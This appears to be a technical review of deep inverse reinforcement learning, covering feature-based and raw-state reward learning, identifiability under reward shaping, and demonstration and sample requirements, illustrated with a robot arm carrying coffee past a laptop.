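# Deep inverse reinforcement learning from raw states: data needs and generalisation

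## Learning a reward from demonstrations: features, raw states and deep networks

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a goal from recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each situation an agent can be in, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. IRL instead takes recordings of an expert doing a task and looks for a reward function that makes the expert's behaviour optimal or nearly so. It is useful when demonstrating a task is easier than writing a reward function for it. Driving is a standard example, since drivers trade speed against safety and comfort without putting numbers on them.

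Older IRL methods compute the reward from a short list of quantities chosen by an engineer. Since about 2015, researchers have also fitted neural networks that take in the raw description of a situation, such as joint angles or pixels, and learn the relevant quantities from the demonstrations. Critics usually complain that these networks need more demonstrations and go wrong in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Following one small task through the successive methods helps show where this complaint comes from.

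### A cup, a laptop and a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a desk with an open laptop on it. The standard formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. Each state is a complete description of the situation, including the angles of the arm's joints, the position and tilt of the cup, and the position of the laptop. The actions are what the arm can do next, such as applying particular torques with its motors. A transition model, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. Many formulations add a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

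A policy gives the arm's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every state. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. A demonstration is a recording of an expert doing the task. Here, the expert guides the arm by hand to move the cup round the laptop to the far side of the desk, while the robot logs the sequence of states and actions, called a trajectory and written τ. IRL starts from a set of these trajectories and a description of the task that lacks only the reward.

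The case for IRL over copying the expert's actions rests on the reward generalising further. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that must cross a city quickly. If the robot copies the expert, it learns to turn right at a particular intersection but not what to do at intersections the expert never visited. If it has instead learned a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration. A reward may also suit a machine whose body differs from the expert's, for which the expert's exact movements would be wrong.

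### Weights times features

Early methods kept the problem small by assuming a simple form for the reward. A feature is a number computed from the state, and the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s)

For the cup, φ₁ might be the distance to the laptop, φ₂ the tilt of the cup and φ₃ the distance still to go. The engineer writes these three features, and the algorithm only has to find their weights, presumably positive for φ₁ and negative for the other two.

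In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. This set always has many members, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. For state spaces too large for a table of rewards, they used the linear form.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to live with this. Take a policy π and add up each feature along its trajectories, discounting later steps. The expected totals form a vector μ(π), the policy's feature expectations. Because the reward is linear, the expected total reward of the policy is just w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. Near-matches work too. If the true weight vector has length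 at most 1, and the learner's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

This is why early IRL aimed to match the expert's average feature values. The learner only has to tilt the cup as little, and keep it as far from the laptop, as the expert does on average. It can do this without knowing how much the expert minds a tilted cup compared with a nearby laptop.

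The algorithm starts with any policy and computes its feature expectations. It then repeatedly looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy that is optimal for those weights, and adds it to the policies found so far. When the margin falls below ε, it stops and returns the policy that best matches the expert. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but they guarantee performance close to the expert's, as measured by that unknown reward.

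The guarantee holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. Suppose the person guiding the arm also keeps it away from a phone on the desk, but no φ measures the distance to the phone. The learner can then match all three feature averages exactly and still drip coffee on the phone. More demonstrations will not help, because the learned reward has no weight for distance to the phone.

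### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Matching averages also leaves a choice open, since many different mixtures of trajectories have the same feature averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it by taking the mixture with the highest entropy, which is the most spread-out one that still matches. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the outcome as the "most non-committal consistent reward". Where actions have certain outcomes, the resulting distribution has a simple form:

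p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory. The partition function, Z, is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over every trajectory the arm could take (an integral if states are continuous). Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. When the outcomes of actions are random, the formula also includes the transition probabilities along the trajectory as factors. A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, treats chance more carefully by letting each action depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

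The exponential form allows for an expert who makes mistakes, because a trajectory's probability falls exponentially as its reward falls but never reaches zero. This suited Ziebart and colleagues, who worked with noisy records of real driving.

It also turns IRL into an ordinary fitting problem. Write θ for the adjustable parameters of the reward and choose θ so that the demonstrations are as probable as possible. The average log-probability of a demonstration is

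L(θ) = (average of R(τ) over the demonstrations) − log Z

Changing θ changes both terms. The derivative of log Z works out as the sum, over all trajectories, of p(τ) times ∂R(τ)/∂θ, which is an average over trajectories drawn from the model itself. Hence

∂L/∂θ = (average of ∂R(τ)/∂θ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∂R(τ)/∂θ over the model's own trajectories)

Each step of fitting therefore raises the reward of what the expert did and lowers the reward of what the current model predicts. Suppose the cup can take three routes, with current rewards of 2 for a wide arc round the laptop, 1 for a close pass and 0 for the straight line over the keyboard. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so Z is about 11.11 and the routes have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If every demonstration takes the wide arc, the gradient is about 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 for the arc's reward, −0.24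 for the close pass and −0.09 for the straight line. The gradient shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the arc. It never reaches zero here, because widening the gap between the arc's reward and the others always makes the demonstrations slightly more probable, so practical methods add a penalty to keep the parameters small.

With a linear reward, ∂R(τ)/∂θ is the trajectory's feature totals. The gradient is then the expert's feature averages minus the model's, and it reaches zero when the two match, which is the same goal as before. Three features give three conditions to satisfy. The derivation requires R to be differentiable in θ but not linear, so R can also be a neural network.

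### Why networks took over from lists

Researchers developed deep IRL because nobody can list every relevant feature in advance. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) gives examples of features that earlier researchers had built into their rewards: indicators for collisions and for driving on grass, the known goal position of a grasp and, for a robot learning table tennis, the distance of the ball from the opponent's elbow. A person who has never analysed the task will not think of a feature like the last one, and for some tasks even experts cannot identify the right features by intuition.

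Even a complete list of features would not be enough, because a weighted sum cannot express how features interact. A cup near the laptop is dangerous only if it is full, but a weighted sum of "fullness" and "distance" counts distance the same whether the cup is full or empty. Before deep IRL, researchers had tried rewards made of logical combinations of features, as well as boosting and Gaussian processes (a smooth kind of curve-fitting that infers a state's reward from those of similar states). Finn and colleagues point out that these methods still generally worked from features rather than raw states.

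In end-to-end deep IRL, one network maps the raw state to the reward and has to learn the features and their weights together. A list of three features specifies what matters and excludes everything else. Without that list, the algorithm has only the demonstrations to show which parts of the state are irrelevant. If the person holding the arm happened to keep its elbow high in every demonstration, a reward for a raised elbow fits the recordings about as well as a reward for distance from the laptop. Finn and colleagues acknowledged this concern in 2016, writing that researchers generally thought complex representations a poor fit for IRL because tying the right element of the state to the goal is hard enough with simple linear ones.

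### Three ways to fit the network

The first average in the gradient is easy to compute by running the network over the recorded states. The second, over the model's own trajectories, is harder because those trajectories haven't been recorded and the average changes every time the reward changes. Three well-known algorithms obtain it in different ways.

In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) calculated it directly on a grid. In the desk example, the desk would be divided into square cells, and the cup would move from cell to cell. One round of training goes as follows.

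1. The network reads the map and assigns a reward to every cell.
2. Dynamic programming works backwards from the goal. The goal has value 0, and each action's value Q(s,a) is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next cell. The value V(s) of a cell is a soft maximum over its actions, log Σ exp Q(s,a). Repeated sweeps over the grid bring these numbers to rest.
3. The policy follows from them: the probability of an action is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).
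4. The algorithm places one unit of probability on the starting cell and pushes it forward under this policy, adding up how often the model expects to visit each cell.
5. It subtracts these expected visits from the expert's visits. The difference, cell by cell, is the error signal that backpropagation carries into the network's weights.

A cell gains reward in the next round if the expert visits it more often than the model does. The network is fully convolutional, so it slides the same small filters over the whole map and returns a reward map of the same size. With filters one cell wide, it can use only the features supplied for each cell. In the raw version, the input records only which object, if any, is in each cell, and the network must compute distances and neighbourhoods using filters three cells wide in the first two of its five layers. The method needs a known transition model and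 few enough states to iterate over all of them. The Objectworld test maps have 32 × 32 cells, whereas an arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint would have ten million states, even without counting the joints' speeds.

Finn and colleagues dropped both requirements by estimating Z from samples. (They learn a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed; the formulas here keep to rewards.) If the robot executes M trajectories drawn from some distribution q, then

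Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)

Dividing by q(τ) corrects for having drawn some trajectories more often than others. The estimate is still poor if q rarely produces the high-reward trajectories that matter. The ideal q would be proportional to exp(R(τ)), but that depends on the reward, which is not yet known. Guided cost learning therefore improves q and the reward together. The robot runs its current controller and adds the resulting trajectories to a pool. The algorithm updates the reward network on the demonstrations and the pool, using the gradient above with the corrected samples in place of trajectories from the model. It then improves the controller under the new reward, limiting how much the controller can change in one step, and the robot runs again. The procedure produces both a reward and a working controller without needing to know the dynamics in advance.

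When the batches of samples were small, Finn and colleagues had to add demonstrations to the samples. Otherwise the objective often became unbounded, because the network could keep raising the reward of the demonstrations while no sample was close enough to them to raise Z as well. They also found the usual penalty on parameter size too weak for a network, so they added two more penalties. One discourages abrupt changes in the reward along a trajectory. The other, for tasks that involve reaching a target, favours rewards that rise steadily during a demonstration. Both are structural priors, preferences that narrow the range of possible rewards, so even this early "raw state" method did not rely on the demonstrations alone.

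Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the estimate of Z with a contest. A policy produces trajectories, and a discriminator, a classifier, tries to tell the policy's steps from the expert's. The discriminator has a special form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, f is a learned function, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, which is known and doesn't have to be learned. Training alternates between teaching the discriminator to classify the steps and training the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D reduces this reward to f − log π(a|s), which is the learned score plus a bonus for unlikely actions that keeps the policy's entropy up.

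The special form is what leaves a reward behind at the end. Once the policy imitates the expert perfectly, no classifier can do better than D = ½ everywhere. In generative adversarial imitation learning, an otherwise similar method with an unrestricted discriminator, that constant is all that remains, and it says nothing about the task. Here D = ½ forces exp(f) to equal π(a|s), so f still carries information about which actions are good. To extract something reusable from it, Fu and colleagues split f into parts:

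f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. The terms in h amount to a bonus for progress. Along a trajectory they cancel except at the two ends, so they leave the optimal policy unchanged and demonstrations cannot rule them out. But a reward that has absorbed such bonuses may mislead an agent once the dynamics change. Giving them a network of their own, and letting g see only the state, is meant to leave g as the portable part. The algorithm also scores single steps, where an earlier adversarial design scored whole trajectories and learned poorly because its estimates were too noisy.

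### What the claim says and how to test it

The claim under test is that end-to-end deep IRL needs more demonstrations than IRL on well-chosen features, and that the rewards it learns do worse in situations the demonstrations did not cover. Wulfmeier and colleagues already reported a version of the first part, noting that their raw-input network needed additional demonstrations to reach equal accuracy. Either part could be true without the other. A network might need many demonstrations but then generalise well, or it might fit a few demonstrations perfectly but fail when an object such as a laptop is moved.

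"More data" can mean more demonstrations, which take an expert's time, or more environment samples, the trajectories that the learner generates for itself, which take robot hours or computing time. The grid method uses no environment samples because it calculates from a known model. For Finn and colleagues, people gave between 25 and 30 demonstrations per task by guiding a real robot's arm, and the algorithm used a further 75 to 130 trajectories from the robot to learn the reward, not counting those used to optimise it afterwards. Fu and colleagues supplied 50 demonstrations on their imitation benchmarks, and the policy kept collecting new trajectories in simulation throughout training. A single total would hide the fact that a method can use little of one kind of data and a lot of the other.

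"Generalisation" covers at least three different tests.

- **Unseen states.** The task and its rules stay the same, but the reward has to score arrangements that no demonstration contained. Wulfmeier and colleagues did this by generating random new maps. For the cup, the laptop would stand somewhere else.
- **New starts or goals.** The arm begins elsewhere or must deliver the cup elsewhere. Finn and colleagues moved the slot for a dish and the target cup for pouring.
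- **Changed dynamics.** The same action now leads to a different state. Fu and colleagues moved the walls of a maze between training and testing, and in another experiment disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged robot.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a network that recognises laptops anywhere on the desk may still have learned a reward tied to the movements of one arm. Good imitation in the original setting is even weaker evidence, and Fu and colleagues concede that their imitation benchmarks are in a sense "testing on the training set".

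When researchers have written the true reward themselves for a simulation, they can measure how far a learned reward falls short. Wulfmeier and colleagues used the expected value difference, which is the true reward that an optimal policy would earn minus the true reward earned by a policy trained on the learned reward. A difference of zero means that the learned reward is as good as the true one in that setting, even if the two functions are very different.

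Reward transfer means training a new policy on a learned reward in a setting that the demonstrations did not cover. It tests the reward only if the reward stays fixed. Guided cost learning can also keep updating its reward while it trains at the new position, and on their hardest tasks Finn and colleagues found that this typically succeeded more often than reusing a finished reward. They attribute this to samples from the new setting, which add variation that the demonstrations lack. Such a success depends on the whole procedure, including the extra environment samples, so it does not show how well the original reward would have transferred on its own.

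## Theory: how far demonstrations determine the reward

If the person moving the cup gave infinitely many demonstrations, the robot would know the exact probability of the expert taking each action in each state, but many rewards would still fit that policy. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out exactly which rewards fit under a common model of the expert.

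Their expert maximises the expected total reward plus λ times the entropy of the policy at each step. Such an expert favours better actions but takes every action with some probability, and a larger λ means more random choices. Let π be the expert's policy, and choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward produces π with v as its value function, the expected total from each state:

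f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected value of v(s′))

Since v is arbitrary, each way of assigning numbers to states gives a different reward consistent with the policy. Counting gives the same result. With n states and k actions, a reward has n × k entries, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. The policy shows how an action compares with the alternatives in the same state, but not how good it is to be in that state.

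If the expert is strictly optimal and never randomises, the demonstrations reveal even less, because they show which action is best but not by how much. A reward that assigns any positive value to the expert's action and zero to the others fits the demonstrations perfectly.

### Constants, shaping and unvisited states

Some of this freedom is harmless. If all trajectories have the same length, adding 5 to the reward at every step raises all their totals equally, so the same policy remains optimal. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also leaves a strictly optimal policy unchanged. The scale does matter for an entropy-regularised expert with a known λ, because doubling the reward makes the expert's choices less random. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes representational ambiguity, which it classes as superficial,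 from experimental ambiguity, which a learner can remove by watching the expert in other environments.

Potential shaping is more troublesome. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and define

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms have the same form as the h terms in adversarial IRL and cancel along a trajectory in the same way, so the optimal policy stays the same. Ng and co-authors proved this in 1999 and, according to Fu and colleagues, also showed that no other kind of change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics are unknown. Changing the free function v in the formula above also changes the reward by a shaping term, averaged over the possible next states.

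States that the expert never visits are another source of ambiguity. If no policy can reach a state, its reward has no effect on behaviour and could be anything. If the expert could reach a state but never does, the demonstrations give only an upper limit on its reward, which can't be high enough to make the detour worthwhile. A person who never lifts a cup onto a shelf might dislike the shelf strongly or only slightly.

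### A reward and its shaped copy

A small example, adapted from Fu and colleagues by adding an action for staying put, shows why shaping matters. The agent starts in state S, where it can go left to state A, go right to state B or stay. From A and B it can only go back to S. Leaving A gives a reward of 1, leaving B gives −1, and every other action gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The shaped copy uses a Φ of 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B.

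| State and action | True reward | Shaped copy |
|---|---|---|
| S, left | 0 | 0.9 |
| S, stay | 0 | 0 |
| S, right | 0 | −0.9 |
| A, back | 1 | 0 |
| B, back | −1 | 0 |

Under the true reward, a trip to A and back is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Under the copy, it is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9. A trip to B is worth −0.9 under both. The best policy under both rewards is therefore to go to A and back forever, for a total of 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. Any demonstration of this policy is equally consistent with both rewards.

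If one transition changes so that left leads to B, the agent should stay at S under the true reward, because either trip loses 0.9. The copy still gives a reward of 0.9 for choosing left and no penalty for leaving B, so an agent trained on it goes left forever. Its total reward is 4.74 under the copy and −4.74 under the true reward.

The failure depends on how the learner represents the reward. The copy in the table depends only on state and action, so its entry of 0.9 for the action left reflects where left used to lead. A copy that also took the next state as input would give −0.9 for arriving at B, and the agent would correctly stay at S.

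An unrestricted learned reward tends to copy the expert's policy. Without the split into g and h, adversarial IRL learns f = log π(a|s), which is Cao and colleagues' formula with λ = 1 and v = 0. It rewards the agent for doing what the expert did in the training environment, whether or not those actions still have the same effects.

### Watching the expert in more than one environment

The ambiguity arises because a demonstration mixes the immediate reward of an action with the value of the state it leads to. A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor, or in different dynamics, mixes them differently. Cao and colleagues prove that two such experts can determine the reward up to a constant. The learner must know both policies exactly, as well as λ, the discount factors and the dynamics. The two environments must also be "value-distinguishing", which means that adding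 a constant is the only change to the reward that counts as shaping in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also considers experts who share a reward but differ in dynamics or discount factor.

In the three-state example, two discount factors are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Fixing the reward for staying at S removes that constant. Suppose a candidate reward subtracts x from the reward for leaving A. To explain an expert with a discount factor of 0.9, it must add 0.9x to the reward for going left, and to explain one with a discount factor of 0.5, it must add 0.5x. Both can hold only if x is zero, and the same argument applies to B.

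Two sets of dynamics may not be enough. Suppose the learner observes the expert in the original environment and in the altered one where left leads to B, both with a discount factor of 0.9, and that A and B each have a potential of 1. Shaping then adds 0.9 to the reward for going left or right and subtracts 1 from the reward for leaving A or B. This is valid shaping in both environments because left and right always lead to A or B. In a third environment, left leads to A again but right leaves the agent at S. The shaped reward there is 0.9 at every step for choosing right, but only 0.9 every two steps for going to A. The agent therefore chooses right forever and gets no true reward.

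Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare environments by the space of reward changes that the expert's behaviour in each cannot reveal. They measure the difference between these spaces with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces of more dimensions. If two experts acted under sufficiently different dynamics, a reward learned from both transfers to any dynamics. With only one expert, transfer is guaranteed only for local changes to the dynamics.

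Some environments may also need fewer demonstrations than others to determine the reward. Cao and colleagues point out that if two environments only just distinguish the rewards, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measure the information in each environment by how sensitive its optimal policy is to small changes in the reward. This sensitivity is zero for changes due to shaping or in unreachable states, so no number of trajectories can identify them. Their learner chooses the dynamics in which the expert should demonstrate next, and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines. However, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

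### One environment with a deadline

Demonstrations from one environment can be enough to determine the reward if the expert has a known time limit. Kim and co-authors proved this in 2021 for an entropy-regularised expert in a deterministic environment, with a reward that doesn't change over time and no extra final reward. Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with random outcomes and to any known final reward.

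A deadline helps identify the reward because the expert's policy changes as time runs out. With one step left, only the immediate reward matters. In the three-state example with λ = 1, an expert at S under the true reward then picks left, right and staying equally often, since all three earn 0. Under the shaped copy, it would pick left about 64% of the time. Observing the last step therefore distinguishes two rewards that demonstrations without a deadline could not. With two steps left, the choice at S also reflects what the expert can earn by leaving A or B. The learner already knows how the immediate rewards at S compare, so it can work out the rest up to a constant.

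The dynamics must allow enough variety. Cao and colleagues show that, when outcomes are certain, it is enough that the agent can stay in the starting state and can reach every other state within d steps, provided the deadline is at least d + 1 steps away. In the example, d is 1, so a deadline two steps away is enough. If the agent could not stay at S, it would have to alternate between S and one of the other two states. The learner could then add c to every reward at S and subtract c/0.9 from every reward at A and B without changing the expert's behaviour at any step, however distant the deadline.

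The result also requires recordings that show how much time the expert had left, but a person moving a cup across a desk at leisure may have no time limit.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues instead restrict which rewards the learner can represent. The true reward in the example depends only on the state: 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B. The shaped copy gives different rewards to different actions at S, so a network that takes only the state as input cannot produce it.

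Their theorem for adversarial IRL makes this general. If training reaches its optimum, the state-only part g of the discriminator equals the true reward plus a constant, and the shaping part h equals the optimal value function plus a constant. The theorem has several assumptions:

- the true reward depends only on the state, and so does g;
- each action has one certain outcome;
- the expert follows the maximum-entropy model, and the learner recovers the optimal discriminator exactly;
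- the dynamics satisfy a decomposability condition.

For the last of these, two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition holds when every state is linked to every other.

The proof depends on these links. Suppose a second state-only reward gives the same policy. The two rewards must then differ by a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), that does not depend on the action, so all the states that s can lead to must have the same potential. Since the links connect every state, Φ is constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant. In the example, S can lead to A, B or S itself, so all three states are linked. If the agent couldn't stay at S, S would not be linked to the others and the proof would fail.

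Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward which gives the right policy in all dynamics must depend only on the state. Their counterexample establishes this for rewards that depend on the action. The claim seems too strong for rewards that also depend on the next state, because a full shaping term leaves the optimal policy unchanged in any dynamics, as the 1999 result showed.

The state-only theorem holds however complicated g is, so it covers a deep network on raw states as well as a short list of features. Restricting the reward to states can still be wrong for the task. If the person holding the arm also avoids jerky motor torques, the true reward depends on actions, and a state-only network cannot represent that dependence.

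### When features help and when they exclude the answer

Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of listed features removes ambiguity in much the same way. If the example has two features, one marking state A and the other marking state B, the shaped copy is impossible because neither feature varies with the action at S. More generally, shaping can mislead the learner only if the shaping term is a weighted sum of the features. A reward with three weights can be wrong in far fewer ways than one with n × k free entries.

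The same narrowing can exclude every useful reward. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies linear Markov decision processes, where both the reward and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. Its Proposition 3.1 gives a condition under which the feasible reward set contains only the zero reward.

They illustrate it with two states, two actions and a single step. The expert always takes the first action. If the feature equals 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, any positive weight explains the expert's choices. Suppose instead that the feature equals 1 for the first action in the first state and the second action in the second state, and 0 otherwise. The expert's choice in the first state then requires a weight of at least zero, and the choice in the second state requires a weight of at most zero, so only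 a weight of zero explains both.

A plain table of rewards would explain this expert's behaviour, so the expert is not at fault. Matching feature averages would not expose the problem. If the two states are equally likely, the expert's average for the bad feature is ½, and so is the average for an agent choosing at random. The learner could therefore match the expert's average exactly and still act at random.

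The proposition requires that no flat boundary separate the features of all the expert's actions from those of all the alternatives, pooled across states. This condition seems too broad as worded, because the expert's action only has to score higher than the alternatives in the same state. Suppose a single feature is 1 for the expert's action and 0.8 for the alternative in one state, and 0.2 and 0 in another. The pooled values overlap, yet any positive weight explains the expert. Only the zero reward remains when different states require conflicting weights, as in the two-state example.

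A single state can cause such a conflict. With the good feature and any number of states, an expert who always takes the first action is consistent with every non-negative weight. If the expert takes the second action in one state, the only consistent weight is zero. Lazzati and colleagues call the feasible set "unstable" for this reason, and propose grading rewards by how compatible they are with the demonstrations instead of recovering the exact set.

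A network that takes raw states as input avoids the conflict because it can assign a separate reward to each state and action. But this also brings back the n free numbers that a good list of features would have removed.

### Averaging the feasible rewards

Without further environments or trustworthy features, a planner still has to use some reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing methods into three groups. The first takes any reward that fits, which may not be the right one. The second chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable feasible reward, which can be too cautious. The third averages over the feasible rewards.

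Averaging requires choosing how to weight the rewards, because the feasible set is unbounded. Lazzati and Metelli prove that one natural choice, giving equal weight to all rewards with entries between −1 and 1, can favour some expert policies over others before the learner sees any data. They instead limit the size of the value function and of each action's advantage, which is the difference in expected return between taking that action and following the optimal policy. Within these limits, all the policies they consider correspond to equal volumes of rewards.

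For a strictly optimal expert, the average, or centroid, is then 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for every other action there. For an entropy-regularised expert whose demonstrations cover all states, it is log π(a|s), up to scale. In the formula of Cao and colleagues, the free function v is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages out and leaves only the log π term. Adversarial IRL recovers the same function when its reward is not restricted to depend on the state alone.

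Planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the expert's true reward. Planning with it in a new environment tends to give a policy that repeats the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a 10 × 10 grid where an expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new environment, each arrow action moved the agent the opposite way, but the planned policy still favoured the demonstrated actions. In the three-state example, the policy would still go left after the environment changed so that left led to B. The centroid is a reasonable compromise without other information, but averaging cannot show whether the expert preferred the action of going left or the state it originally led to.

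### Demonstrators who are not optimal

The results so far assume that the expert is optimal or follows a known model of randomness. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead studies several imperfect demonstrators. Each has a declared ε, which limits how far the demonstrator's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within its limit. Rewards must be non-negative and add up to one over all state-action pairs, which gives ε a fixed meaning.

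Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. The set is guaranteed to shrink if the new demonstrator is good enough and does something new, specifically if ε is below α/N. Here α is the share of the new demonstrator's discounted time spent on state-action pairs that nobody had tried before, and N is the number of pairs already tried. With 100 pairs already tried and 30% of the new demonstrator's time spent on new ones, the set is guaranteed to shrink if ε is below 0.003. This threshold is less strict than it looks because the rewards add up to one and so are small on average. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so the set may shrink even when ε is larger.

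Kim and colleagues give two ways to get close to the feasible set that an optimal expert would have produced. The first requires a small average ε and a mixture of demonstrators that spends its time almost as the optimal expert would, even if no single demonstrator does. The second doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal, but the demonstrators must be varied enough that each badly wrong reward violates at least one declared limit. They also construct cases where a maximum-entropy estimator and a ranking-based one keep a fixed error while the error bound for their own method can be made arbitrarily small.

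These guarantees depend on accurate values of ε. If someone declares a poor demonstrator to be nearly optimal, the learner may discard the true reward, as can also happen with a bad feature list. If the declared limits are too loose, they rule out very few rewards. Even with correct limits, the target is the whole set of rewards feasible for an optimal expert, not the expert's own reward. That set always includes a constant reward, so Kim and colleagues still need a further rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

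## Theory: how many demonstrations and environment samples are needed

A robot that learns from people has to estimate the expert's policy from a limited number of demonstrations, and it may also have to learn from its own trials how the environment responds. The amount of data it needs depends on what it is trying to get right. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers have proved guarantees for different performance measures, so two bounds can look contradictory when they concern different goals.

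### Matching the expert's feature averages

The algorithm of Abbeel and Ng uses demonstrations only to estimate the expert's feature averages. Suppose there are d features with values between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. Abbeel and Ng prove that the following number of demonstrations, m, is enough:

m ≥ 2d / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2d/δ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy then has an expected total reward at most ε below the expert's, measured by the expert's unknown reward function.

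No policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, so ε(1 − γ) is the acceptable loss as a fraction of that maximum. If that fraction is a tenth and δ is 0.05, the cup task, which has three features, requires 600 × log 120, or about 2,900 demonstrations. A task with 64 features requires about 100,000. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so dividing the desk into finer cells would not raise either figure.

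The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that the average of m bounded samples is far from the true mean. For one feature, the probability of an error above t is at most 2 exp(−2t²m). Adding this up over d features puts the 2d inside the logarithm. The d outside the logarithm appears because the proof measures the gap between two lists of averages as a straight-line distance, and d errors of size t can produce a distance of t√d. This outer d is avoidable because the absolute weights add up to at most 1, so the loss can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. An algorithm that matched the averages by limiting that largest error would need 2 log(2d/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))² demonstrations, or about 1,600 for 64 features.

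Even that is far more than Abbeel and Ng needed in practice. They tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 × 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. A few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance, and even fewer were needed when they specified which regions carried a reward.

They also show that an incomplete feature list adds a loss at most proportional to the largest difference, in any state, between the true reward and a weighted sum of the features. Leaving out the phone on the desk therefore adds little loss if the expert hardly cares about it.

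The bound does not count environment samples. Each round of the algorithm trains a new policy, and Abbeel and Ng assume a solver that always finds the optimal one. Their grid experiments used an exact solver, which did not have to learn the dynamics from the demonstrations. A robot without a model of its environment would have to collect environment samples to train each policy.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give better rates for an entropy-regularised learner with the same kind of reward, a weighted sum of fixed features. They use the KL divergence to measure how much the learner's distribution over trajectories differs from the expert's. With m demonstrations, the part of this divergence that better weights could remove falls in proportion to 1/m, whereas earlier IRL guarantees gave 1/√m. Halving that part therefore takes twice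 as many demonstrations instead of four times as many.

The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/m, so halving the error itself still takes four times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this rate is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, when outcomes are certain and the expert fits the model. They measure an error in the weights by how much it changes the fit to the expert's behaviour, which excludes errors that cannot be detected from demonstrations. The features may be hand-made or come from a pretrained network, but they must be fixed before the reward is fitted.

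### Recovering every feasible reward

Lazzati and colleagues set a harder goal, recovering the whole feasible reward set to a given accuracy. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that the number of expert samples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even in a linear Markov decision process with known features and even if the learner can ask for the expert's action in any state it chooses.

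The proof again uses a single feature that marks the first of two actions. If the expert chooses that action in every state but one, the only weight consistent with all its choices is zero. A learner that has checked 5,000 of 10,000 states still has an even chance of having missed the exception.

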